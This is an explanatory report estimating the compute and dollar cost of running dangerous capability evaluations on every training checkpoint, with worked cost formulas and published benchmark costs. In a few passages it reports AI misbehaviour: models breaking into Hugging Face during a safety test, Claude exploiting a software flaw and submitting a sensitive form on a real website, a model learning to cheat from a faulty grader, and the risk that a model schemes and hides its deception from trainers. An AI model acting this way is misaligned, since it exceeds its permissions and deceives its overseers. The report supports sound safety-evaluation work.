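# The cost of running dangerous capability evaluations on every training checkpoint

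## What is tested during a training run, and when

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the model along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, contains the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) at that moment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it a snapshot. A checkpoint is a working model, so anyone who has it can load it, ask it questions and give it tools. Dangerous capability evaluations do this to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or automate AI research. Developers run them on some checkpoints and on the version they plan to release. Running them on every checkpoint could reveal a dangerous ability soon after it appears. The cost depends mostly on which evaluations the developer runs, since a day-long hacking exercise costs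 far more than a multiple-choice question.

### Checkpoints and the stages of training

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. A large run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) in sync, so a single failed GPU can stop the whole job. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). After a failure, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since. If checkpoints are saved every 30 minutes, a failure at Meta's scale loses an average of 15 minutes of work, or 4,096 GPU-hours, according to *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing.

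Lablup, an infrastructure company, followed a smaller run on a cluster of 504 GPUs for 55 days and counted 523 checkpoints. The median gap between them was 2.23 hours for most of that time. Each save took roughly 18 to 32 seconds and wrote about 1.3 terabytes. A standard formula for the best gap is √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. With Lablup's values of 18 seconds and 56.2 hours, the formula gives about 45 minutes, which would have produced some 1,760 checkpoints over the same 55 days.

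The number of checkpoints depends on disk speed and failure rates, and hardly at all on how fast the model is learning, so two neighbouring checkpoints may be nearly the same model. A claim that testing "every checkpoint" costs too much or too little can't be assessed without knowing how many there are. Some checkpoints saved for recovery are also not full copies. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system that saves only the layers whose weights have changed by more than a threshold, then rebuilds the model on restart from layers saved at different times. That is fine for recovery, but a tester would want a full copy from a known point in training.

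Researchers also compare checkpoints to see how abilities grow, and developers go back to them when something goes wrong. A researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for their developers and others, describes a case in which a faulty grader teaches the model to cheat. The developer repairs the grader and branches the run from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. Near the end of the run, developers choose a release candidate from the late checkpoints.

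Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on trillions of tokens (a token is usually a short word or part of one) and learns to predict the next one. This gives it most of its knowledge, but it is still a poor assistant because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. Much of the second stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a person, a program or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many of the model's skills with tools come from this stage.

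A pretraining checkpoint may have learned a good deal about virology and still fail a test because it does not follow the instructions. A late post-training checkpoint follows instructions well but may refuse to answer, so developers keep a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones.

Anthropic tested several ordinary snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate, according to its *System Card* (2026), the document on testing that it published with the model. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic counted the best score any snapshot reached. The last checkpoint is therefore not always the most capable one on a given test, which is some reason to test more than one, though "several" seems to be far fewer than hundreds. Zvi Mowshowitz,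 in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes sampling transcripts of these evaluations from two partially trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only version.

### The kinds of evaluation, from cheap to expensive

The dangerous capabilities that evaluators test for are fairly standard by now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has sections on chemical and biological risks, AI research and cyber. Evaluators also test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains the distinction for general readers. This report calculates only the cost of testing what a model can do.

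Questions with known answers are the cheapest tests to run. The model answers each question once, and a program compares the answer with a key. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. The model scored 0.59, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Once the questions are written, no one needs to supervise the test. However, answering questions about viruses correctly does not show that a model could produce a virus.

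Short agentic tasks are more realistic. In an agentic evaluation, the model works over many steps with tools such as a command line, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Software called the scaffold passes the commands and results back and forth, and the commands run on an isolated computer called the sandbox. Many hacking tests have this form, and the card for Opus 4.6 lists separate groups of them for areas such as websites, cryptography and networks. There can be many tests to run. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark covers 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities, of which Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

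In one biological task from the Opus 5 card, the model received a set of RNA sequences with measured scores. It had to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score as high as possible. It had a GPU, two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. Each model made eight attempts, and the results could be compared directly with those of human candidates who had worked on the same problem for two to three hours. Anthropic calls this an automated evaluation, but it sent the outputs for grading to Dyno Therapeutics, the company behind the task. Anyone who plans to repeat a test hundreds of times should check whether it relies on outside grading.

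Long agentic tasks use the same setup as short ones but run for longer. In a variant of the RNA task, Anthropic gave the model reports on eight earlier attempts, 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Other tasks require something like a whole project and can use many more tokens. Developers are moving towards long tasks because the short ones have become too easy for their models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds on its short AI research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model was safely below the level of concern. It relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and wrote that it might build longer tasks.

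Other tests have the model train models. The Opus 4.6 card lists one on training a language model and another on teaching a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning. These tests can also run and be scored automatically, but each attempt launches training jobs that occupy GPUs in addition to those running the model under test.

The most expensive tests need people. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well participants, who may be novices or trained biologists, do a task with and without the model's help. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from a related exercise in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. The exercise had 16 participants in each of two scenarios and a limit of 16 hours. If everyone used the full time, that is 512 hours of skilled work for one model,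 not counting the time to grade the reports.

All the tests before the human studies can run without people, provided the tests exist and work reliably. Anthropic already divides its tests this way. For Opus 5, it ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots and left out uplift trials, red-teaming and other "resource-intensive evaluations requiring human participants". Anthropic's reason for leaving them out was that Opus 5 did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, which the company had already assessed.

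None of these tests, cheap or expensive, can establish alone whether a model has a dangerous capability. The *Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that current tests could not rule out a given harmful ability. A low score at a checkpoint is evidence that the model failed under the test's conditions, and someone with better prompts or more tokens might get a better result.

### Why test before the run is over

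In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR argues that testing before sale, which is enough for most products, is not enough for AI, because merely having a powerful model creates risks for people outside the company. Somebody can steal the weights, an employee can secretly misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, while staff use it or even during training. METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment, because a company can take a model off the market, but the weights can be stolen as long as they exist.

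Companies have a model for a significant time before releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe weeks or months of internal use, and note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

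Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026 that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," a week after OpenAI's models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a safety test. In the post, which appears in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he expected a capable model with bad goals to do its damage during training or internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents of the same general kind, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.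 The cases found so far had minimal effect.

These reasons for testing earlier don't require testing every checkpoint. METR asks for earlier tests, and at a minimum for tests before widespread internal use, which a developer could satisfy with a few well-timed rounds. The risk of theft begins when the model first becomes worth stealing. That moment is hard to predict, which favours testing at regular intervals, but the intervals can be longer than two hours. Developers' own safety policies also set times for testing, but these cover far fewer than all the saved checkpoints.

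A researcher at Apollo Research gives a separate argument for testing many checkpoints, based on the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. A model might reason openly about deceiving its trainers midway through reinforcement learning but learn to hide this by the end. The researcher puts the chance that scheming would be detectable during post-training and much harder to detect afterwards at somewhat over half, but is very uncertain. This argument concerns what models tend to do, and it applies only partly to what they can do, because a model seldom loses an ability, though it might conceal one. Apollo also intends to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in the answer. It still seems right that tests on intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training and need not delay a release. These tests do use computers that the developer could have put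 to other work.

### What makes up the bill

One pass of a test suite over one checkpoint, with all repeated attempts, is a round. Most of the computing cost of a testing programme comes from the tokens that the model reads and writes, and four quantities determine their number:

total tokens = checkpoints × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

An attempt is one try at one task from start to finish. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually want more than one attempt at each agentic task. The four quantities multiply, so a tenfold rise in two of them makes the total a hundred times larger. The RNA task above has eight attempts of up to a million tokens each, so it uses at most eight million tokens a round, or eight billion over 1,000 checkpoints.

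A token count leaves out the costs of machines and staff. The machine costs include sandboxes, storage, and any GPUs that the model uses inside the task. If the GPU in the RNA task stays reserved for the full two hours, a round takes 16 GPU-hours, and 1,000 rounds take 16,000. People also build the tasks, repair them when they break, read transcripts to check whether a failure was real, and serve as participants in some tests.

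To see how these costs compare it helps to have one case with round numbers. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens and saves 1,000 checkpoints. Evenly spread over pretraining, that is one for every 15 billion tokens. At the typical gap in Lablup's run, 1,000 checkpoints would take about 93 days, so the number is realistic for a long run. The developer has three test suites:

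| | What it holds | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | Automatically scored questions | 5,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Suite B | Agentic tasks | 100 | 10 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Suite C | Long agentic tasks | 20 | 10 | 100 million | 20 billion |

The case and its suites are invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suite B is close to the RNA task in tokens and attempts, but 100 tasks is few for hacking tests. CVE Rediscovery has 1,829 vulnerabilities and would use about 18 billion tokens a round at Suite B's rates, nearly as much as Suite C. The case leaves out studies with human participants and tests in which the model trains other models, because most of their cost may be for people or GPUs.

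## The compute of one round as a share of training compute

The chips that run an evaluation round could otherwise be training the model, so it makes sense to measure the round's compute as a share of training compute. A rough estimate needs only the number of tokens the model processes in the round and the number it was trained on.

### Deriving the estimate

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. To process one token, a computer multiplies each of the model's weights by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per weight. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. A finished model runs only this calculation, called the forward pass, when it answers a question or works on a task.

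Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, goes through the arithmetic for one layer with n weights. The forward pass costs 2n FLOP. Going backwards, the computer spends 2n FLOP on how the error depends on the layer's input and another 2n on how it depends on the weights. That makes 6n per token, and for a whole model trained on D tokens:

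training compute ≈ 6ND

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) arrives at the same formula, 6ND, with a small extra term for attention that matters later in this section. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, describes 6ND as one of two methods the European Union's AI Act allows. The other multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and degree of use.

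Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). For such models, N is the number of active weights, meaning those used for each token.

A round of T tokens costs 2NT FLOP, because the model only runs forward. Dividing by the cost of training gives:

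2NT ÷ 6ND = T ÷ 3D

N cancels because testing and training use the same model. Doubling the model's size doubles the compute per token for both, so the share stays the same. The 3 remains because training on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it. A round of T tokens therefore takes as much compute as training on another T/3 tokens.

The result holds for any checkpoint, provided the number of active weights does not change during training. If a second model of a different size grades the answers, the result is no longer exact, and the total must also include the grader's compute of 2 FLOP per active weight per token.

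In the worked case D is 15 trillion, so 3D is 45 trillion.

| | Tokens per round | Share of pretraining compute | Training tokens that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 10 million | 0.00002% | 3.3 million |
| Suite B | 1 billion | 0.002% | 330 million |
| Suite C | 20 billion | 0.04% | 6.7 billion |

These shares are for one checkpoint, and testing 1,000 checkpoints multiplies them by 1,000.

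The shares also depend on how much data the developer used. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists small open models trained on 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. A round of Suite C would use 0.67% as much compute as pretraining at 1 trillion tokens and 0.02% as much at 36 trillion. The share is therefore larger for a developer that trains on less data, whatever the size of its model.

Larger runs tend to use more data. Under the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the two grow in proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the weights and ten times the tokens. The share of training compute spent on a fixed evaluation suite then falls to a tenth of its previous value. In practice the suite won't stay fixed, because developers write longer tasks for more capable models.

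### Why a round uses chips less efficiently

T/(3D) is a round's share of training arithmetic, but developers pay for chips by the hour. The chip time a calculation takes depends on utilisation, which is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. If training runs at 40% utilisation and a round at 10%, the round's share of chip time is four times T/(3D).

Training utilisation varies a lot. DeepSeek-V3 reached 39% or 44% on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, depending on how one counts the arithmetic of attention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady rate of 21% on newer B300 GPUs, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small European model, uses 21% for pretraining on older A100 GPUs.

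Running a model has two phases, which use the chip very differently. When the model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens in parallel and uses each weight it fetches from memory many times. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active weights again for each one. An H100 GPU needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Inference Economics of Language Models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If active weights fill that memory, a single attempt can therefore generate at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports that generating tokens this way takes 1 to 8 FLOP for each byte fetched, while an H100 can do about 300 in the time it takes to fetch that byte.

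The remedy is to run many attempts at once, so that the chip fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token of every attempt in the batch. In *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), batching raised one audio model's utilisation of an H100 from about 0.1% to about 10%. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide, says a batch of about 240 is needed to keep one of Google's TPU v5e chips busy. Even with batching, the chip may spend most of its time on memory access. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example in which a batch of 64 on an H20 GPU uses 80% of the memory bandwidth but only 12% of the arithmetic capacity.

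Planners sometimes assume better figures. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) uses fixed values of 45% for reading and 30% for writing on an H100, and 38% and 18% on an A100. It takes these values from published benchmarks, which may describe well-tuned systems.

During training, DeepSeek-V3 processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800 GPUs, or about 1,540 tokens a second per GPU. Training on a token takes as much compute as three forward passes, so this equals forward passes on about 4,630 tokens a second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own speeds for R1, which has the same design as V3, on the same type of GPU. R1 read 4,026 tokens a second per GPU and wrote 1,850. Reading a token therefore took about 1.15 times as much chip time as a forward pass at the training run's speed, and writing one took about 2.5 times as much.

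Other teams have done better. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reached 52,300 tokens a second for reading and 22,300 for writing on each server of eight H100s. Against the same training speed, the factor for writing would be only about 1.7. (H100s have faster connections between chips than H800s, which probably helped.)

An evaluation round may have too few attempts to run this efficiently. The Huawei system used 160 chips to generate text, with a batch of 96 on each, so it handled about 15,000 requests at once. Suite C has only 200 attempts, and attempts on different checkpoints can't share a batch because their weights differ. A developer could use fewer chips, but a model with 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, doesn't fit on eight H100s. With 16 H100s, each GPU would have at most 12 or 13 attempts to run at once,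 and fewer while some attempts wait for tool results.

In the Huawei tests, smaller batches cut each chip's output from 1,943 tokens a second with 96 requests per chip to 974 with 24 and 538 with 8. If an H800 slows down in the same proportion, the factor of 2.5 for writing becomes about 5 at a batch of 24 and about 9 at a batch of 8. The H800 is a different chip, though, and may well slow down differently.

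A factor of five seems reasonable for budgeting an agentic suite, though it is probably somewhat high for tests in which the model mostly reads files and command output. For the full training run, the table uses 2.788 million GPU-hours, the figure *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives for DeepSeek-V3. That model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it closely matches the worked case.

| | Share of arithmetic | Share of chip time, factor 2.5 | Share of chip time, factor 5 | GPU-hours at factor 5 |
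|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 0.00002% | 0.00006% | 0.0001% | 3 |
| Suite B | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.01% | 310 |
| Suite C | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6,200 |

Finishing each attempt sooner means running smaller batches, which costs a developer more because the same tokens take more chip-hours.

### Long contexts

The rule of 2N FLOP per token leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention's compute per new token grows in proportion to the length of the context (the text the model is processing), while the compute for the weights stays the same.

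*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a formula for the size of this effect. In a standard model, attention adds a fraction s/(6h) to the arithmetic done with the weights, where s is the number of tokens in the context and h is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of 10,000, attention adds about 7% at 4,000 tokens. At 60,000 tokens it doubles the compute per token, and at 200,000 a token takes 4.3 times as much compute as the simple rule predicts. An attempt whose context grows steadily from nothing to 200,000 tokens takes about 2.7 times as much compute overall.

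Pretraining mostly uses short contexts, so counting attention adds little to the training compute in the denominator. Attention was about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 250 billion FLOP per training token with sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the 6N rule, and attention probably explains most of the difference. Overall, counting attention raises a long agentic round's share of training compute.

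How much longer prompts add to the compute of a round depends on the model's design. A September 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page covers how long models take to begin answering as the prompt gets longer. For two versions of GPT-5.6, the delay grew with the square of the prompt's length, as standard attention would produce. For Claude 5 models, it grew almost in proportion to the length. A developer can and should measure this on its own model, because the correction could be close to nothing or could more than double the compute estimate.

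Long contexts also take up memory, because the chip stores some intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token for this and Llama 3.1 405B about 516. At 200,000 tokens, this comes to 14 gigabytes per attempt for DeepSeek-V3 and 103 gigabytes for Llama, which is more than an H100 holds. Long contexts therefore leave room for fewer attempts at once, which lowers the chip's utilisation again.

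Multiplying Suite C's share of pretraining compute by 5 for utilisation and by 2.7 for attention raises it to about 0.6%. This is only a rough estimate of a bad case, because the two factors overlap and multiplying them doesn't account for the overlap.

### What to count as training

Pretraining is only part of the training bill, and adding the rest makes the round's share smaller. In reinforcement learning the model first writes an attempt, at 2N FLOP per token, and then learns from it, at 6N. If the developer trains once on each of R tokens written this way, the cost is 8NR, and the share of a round becomes:

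T ÷ (3D + 4R)

With D at 15 trillion and R at 5 trillion, Suite C's share of training compute falls from 0.04% to 0.03%. The effect on chip time could be larger because the model generates so much text during reinforcement learning. The *EngGPT2* paper attributes the low chip utilisation of post-training to this text generation, small batches and frequent waits for chips to synchronise.

R is hard to estimate for the leading companies. Post-training took only about 4,000 of EngGPT2's 250,000 GPU-hours, but that is a small model. OpenAI has published figures for how well its base models predict text, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models. That suggests post-training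 has become important, though a company can improve its post-training without using any particular amount of compute.

To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again before the backward pass. Each training token then takes as much compute as four forward passes instead of three, and a round's share of training compute drops to T/(4D), or 0.03% for Suite C. The factor of 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3 comes from measured training speed, so it already includes any such recomputation, and applying both corrections would count it twice.

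Developers also use compute for small experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five leading developers divide their chips between research, training and serving users. A developer could report its evaluation compute as a percentage of the compute for the final training run or of all the compute it used for research, and the second percentage will always be smaller. Anyone who reports such a percentage should state which total they used.

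### Tokens that an agent sends more than once

Taking T from a bill or a usage log is the easiest way to get the estimate badly wrong. In an agentic evaluation, the model has no memory of earlier steps unless the scaffold supplies it, so the scaffold resends the instructions, every earlier command and every result at each step. A usage log may count all of that as input every time.

Suppose each step adds k tokens to the history. The model receives k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at the last. The total over n steps is:

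k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n+1)/2

Only kn of those tokens were ever new. The rest are repeats, and the ratio of the total to the new tokens is (n+1)/2, so it gets worse as attempts get longer. With k at 1,000:

| Steps | New tokens | Total tokens sent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5.05 million | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500.5 million | 500.5 |

Whether the repeats require much extra computation depends on caching. The intermediate results that a chip stores for each token stay valid as long as everything before that token is unchanged. If the server keeps these results between steps, it can load them for the old history and process only the k new tokens, which adds up to kn tokens over the whole attempt. Without a cache, the model processes kn(n+1)/2 tokens.

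The last row of the table could be an attempt from Suite B, which uses one million tokens. The worked case counts only new tokens, so a round of 1,000 such attempts processes 1 billion tokens and uses 0.002% of pretraining compute. Counting all tokens sent would give 500 billion tokens, or 1.1% of pretraining compute. That estimate would be right if the server had no cache, but about 500 times too high if the cache worked perfectly.

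A cache can fail if the server deletes the stored results during a long tool call, or if the scaffold edits something near the start of the history, which invalidates everything after it. In the 100-step example, if the server has to reprocess a tenth of the repeated tokens, the model processes about 595,000 tokens, six times the number of new ones. Checking the cache before a long programme begins is worthwhile, because a small fault in the scaffold could add more compute than every other correction in this section.

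The scaffold could also send the model less of the history at each step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that for a chain of dependent steps, total input grows with the square of the number of steps if the scaffold replays the full history, but only in proportion to the number of steps if it sends just the result that the next step needs. In their tests on GPT-6 Astra with chains of mathematics problems, sending only what was needed reduced the input. This works when someone knows in advance what each step depends on, which is seldom true of a hacking task. A scaffold that drops history the model needs could also make the model look weaker than it is.

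Even with a perfect cache, each new token still has to attend to the stored ones, which the chip has to fetch from memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes Epoch AI's comparison of chips on this kind of work, which assumes a request with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 GPU does the work of eight H200s on that load, a far greater advantage than it has in raw arithmetic. In a check with a real model, the GB300 ran at about half the predicted speed. Agentic rounds on newer chips may still take less chip time relative to training than the H800 figures suggest.

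A token budget can be ambiguous in the same way. A limit of one million tokens per attempt might cover new tokens, all tokens sent, or only those the model writes, and the first two can differ by a factor of hundreds. In T/(3D), T counts only the tokens actually processed.

### What is public about frontier training runs

Developers of open models often publish N and D, which are enough to estimate training compute as 6ND. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some smaller developers also publish their total training compute, partly because the AI Act has stricter rules for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest model in the *Thomson* report used about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and EngGPT2 used about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

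Training compute is harder to estimate for closed models. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But according to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some 2026 models may well have passed Grok 4.

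As of October 2026, neither developers nor Epoch AI seem to have published a training compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The available figures are rougher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier runs of 2026 as a group, which is less than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos and a model called Spud. The guess is based on 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 H100s, training for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The power, time and utilisation are all assumptions.

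T/(3D) gives a round's share of training compute from the number of training tokens, without the total compute. Someone who knows the total C and the active weights N instead can use 2NT/C. If all of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had gone into pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, the model would need about 5.6 trillion active weights, 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. That is hard to believe, so xAI probably trained on more tokens or used a good part of the compute for reinforcement learning. If the model had 500 billion active weights (a number chosen only for illustration), a round of Suite C would use 0.004% of the training compute, a tenth of its share in the worked case.

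## Tokens and money used by agentic tests

The token counts in the worked case are invented, but several groups have published what their agentic tests used. A single attempt has cost from a fraction of a cent to more than $400. Most of that variation comes from differences in task length, model price and scaffold.

### The cost of an attempt

The most detailed public accounts of these costs come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per attempt and roughly $16 per million tokens.

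A pass is one attempt at every task in a benchmark. Across the models, a pass cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where the agent operates websites. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

Individual passes vary much more in cost than the averages do. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists passes on the same leaderboard costing from $0.12 to $2,829. The cheapest pass on ScienceAgentBench cost $0.19 for 102 tasks, or about 0.2 cents a task. On Online Mind2Web, passes cost $5 to $1,610 for 300 tasks, or 2 cents to $5.37 a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later copy of the leaderboard, counts 242 passes costing about $46,000 in total. Testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks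 cost a median of roughly $800.

Those figures are for models from 2025 and earlier. For newer models, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs collected in June 2026 from a public leaderboard that runs every model with the same scaffold, OpenHands. All five benchmarks cover software or general computer work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost per task |
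|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 | $0.92 to $1.62 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 | $1.19 to $12.48 |
| GAIA | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 | $0.74 to $7.91 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 | $1.24 to $4.39 |

Since the scaffold is the same throughout, the tenfold differences on Commit0 and GAIA come from the models, which differ in price and in how many tokens they use. The order also changes between tests, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on Commit0. A price list is therefore a poor guide to what a new test will cost, and a developer would do better to run a few tasks first and measure their cost.

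Hacking tests cost somewhat more per attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such tests with the company Irregular for *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular instead limited each attempt to 1,000 steps. Its easier tasks averaged under $1 per attempt, medium and most hard ones up to $20, and a few came close to $100.

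### Tests that occupy GPUs

In tests of AI research ability, the agent usually keeps its own GPU for the whole time limit, even if it writes few tokens. The first three rows below come from Hugging Face, which assumes $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1.50 for an A10, an older and weaker GPU. The last row uses the same H100 rate for *InferenceBench* (2026), which gives an agent two hours to make a language model run faster.

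| | One pass | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | 1,800 A10-hours | About $5,500 with o1-preview |
| RE-Bench | 7 research engineering tasks, up to 8 hours each | 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840 for GPUs alone |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate, 12 hours each | 240 A10-hours | About $9,500 with o1 |
| InferenceBench | 4 tasks, three attempts each, 2 hours an attempt | 24 H100-hours | $60 for GPUs alone |

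The dollar figures for MLE-bench and PaperBench are out of date because o1-preview and o1 are models from 2024. The GPU hours are still a good guide, since the time limits set them. In MLE-bench, GPUs accounted for $2,700 of the $5,500, and cheaper tokens would not reduce that. The model used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass, or 1.9 million tokens per attempt, about twice as many as an attempt in Suite B. The range for RE-Bench is wide because its tasks use between one and six H100s, and the upper figure assumes six for every task.

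PaperBench also shows that grading can cost more than the attempt. An attempt to replicate a paper with o1 cost about $400. Another model then graded the work against a list of criteria, which total 8,316 across the 20 papers. Grading cost $66 a paper with o3-mini and would have cost about $830 with o1. OpenAI made a version in which the agent writes the code but does not run the experiments. This halves the cost of attempts and cuts grading to $10 a paper, but a model could write plausible code for an experiment it could not get to work.

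### What a larger token budget reveals

Every agentic test needs a limit on tokens, steps, time or money, because an agent that is stuck may keep trying indefinitely. If the limit is too low, the agent fails tasks that it could have finished. A developer that lowers the limit to save money may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

In the tests with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

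On that curve, the model would succeed about 17.5% of the time at 10 million tokens and 23% at 20 million. If the developer's policy requires stronger security once success reaches 20%, halving the limit from 20 million tokens to 10 million would save at most half of the money, and the test result would no longer trigger the stronger security.

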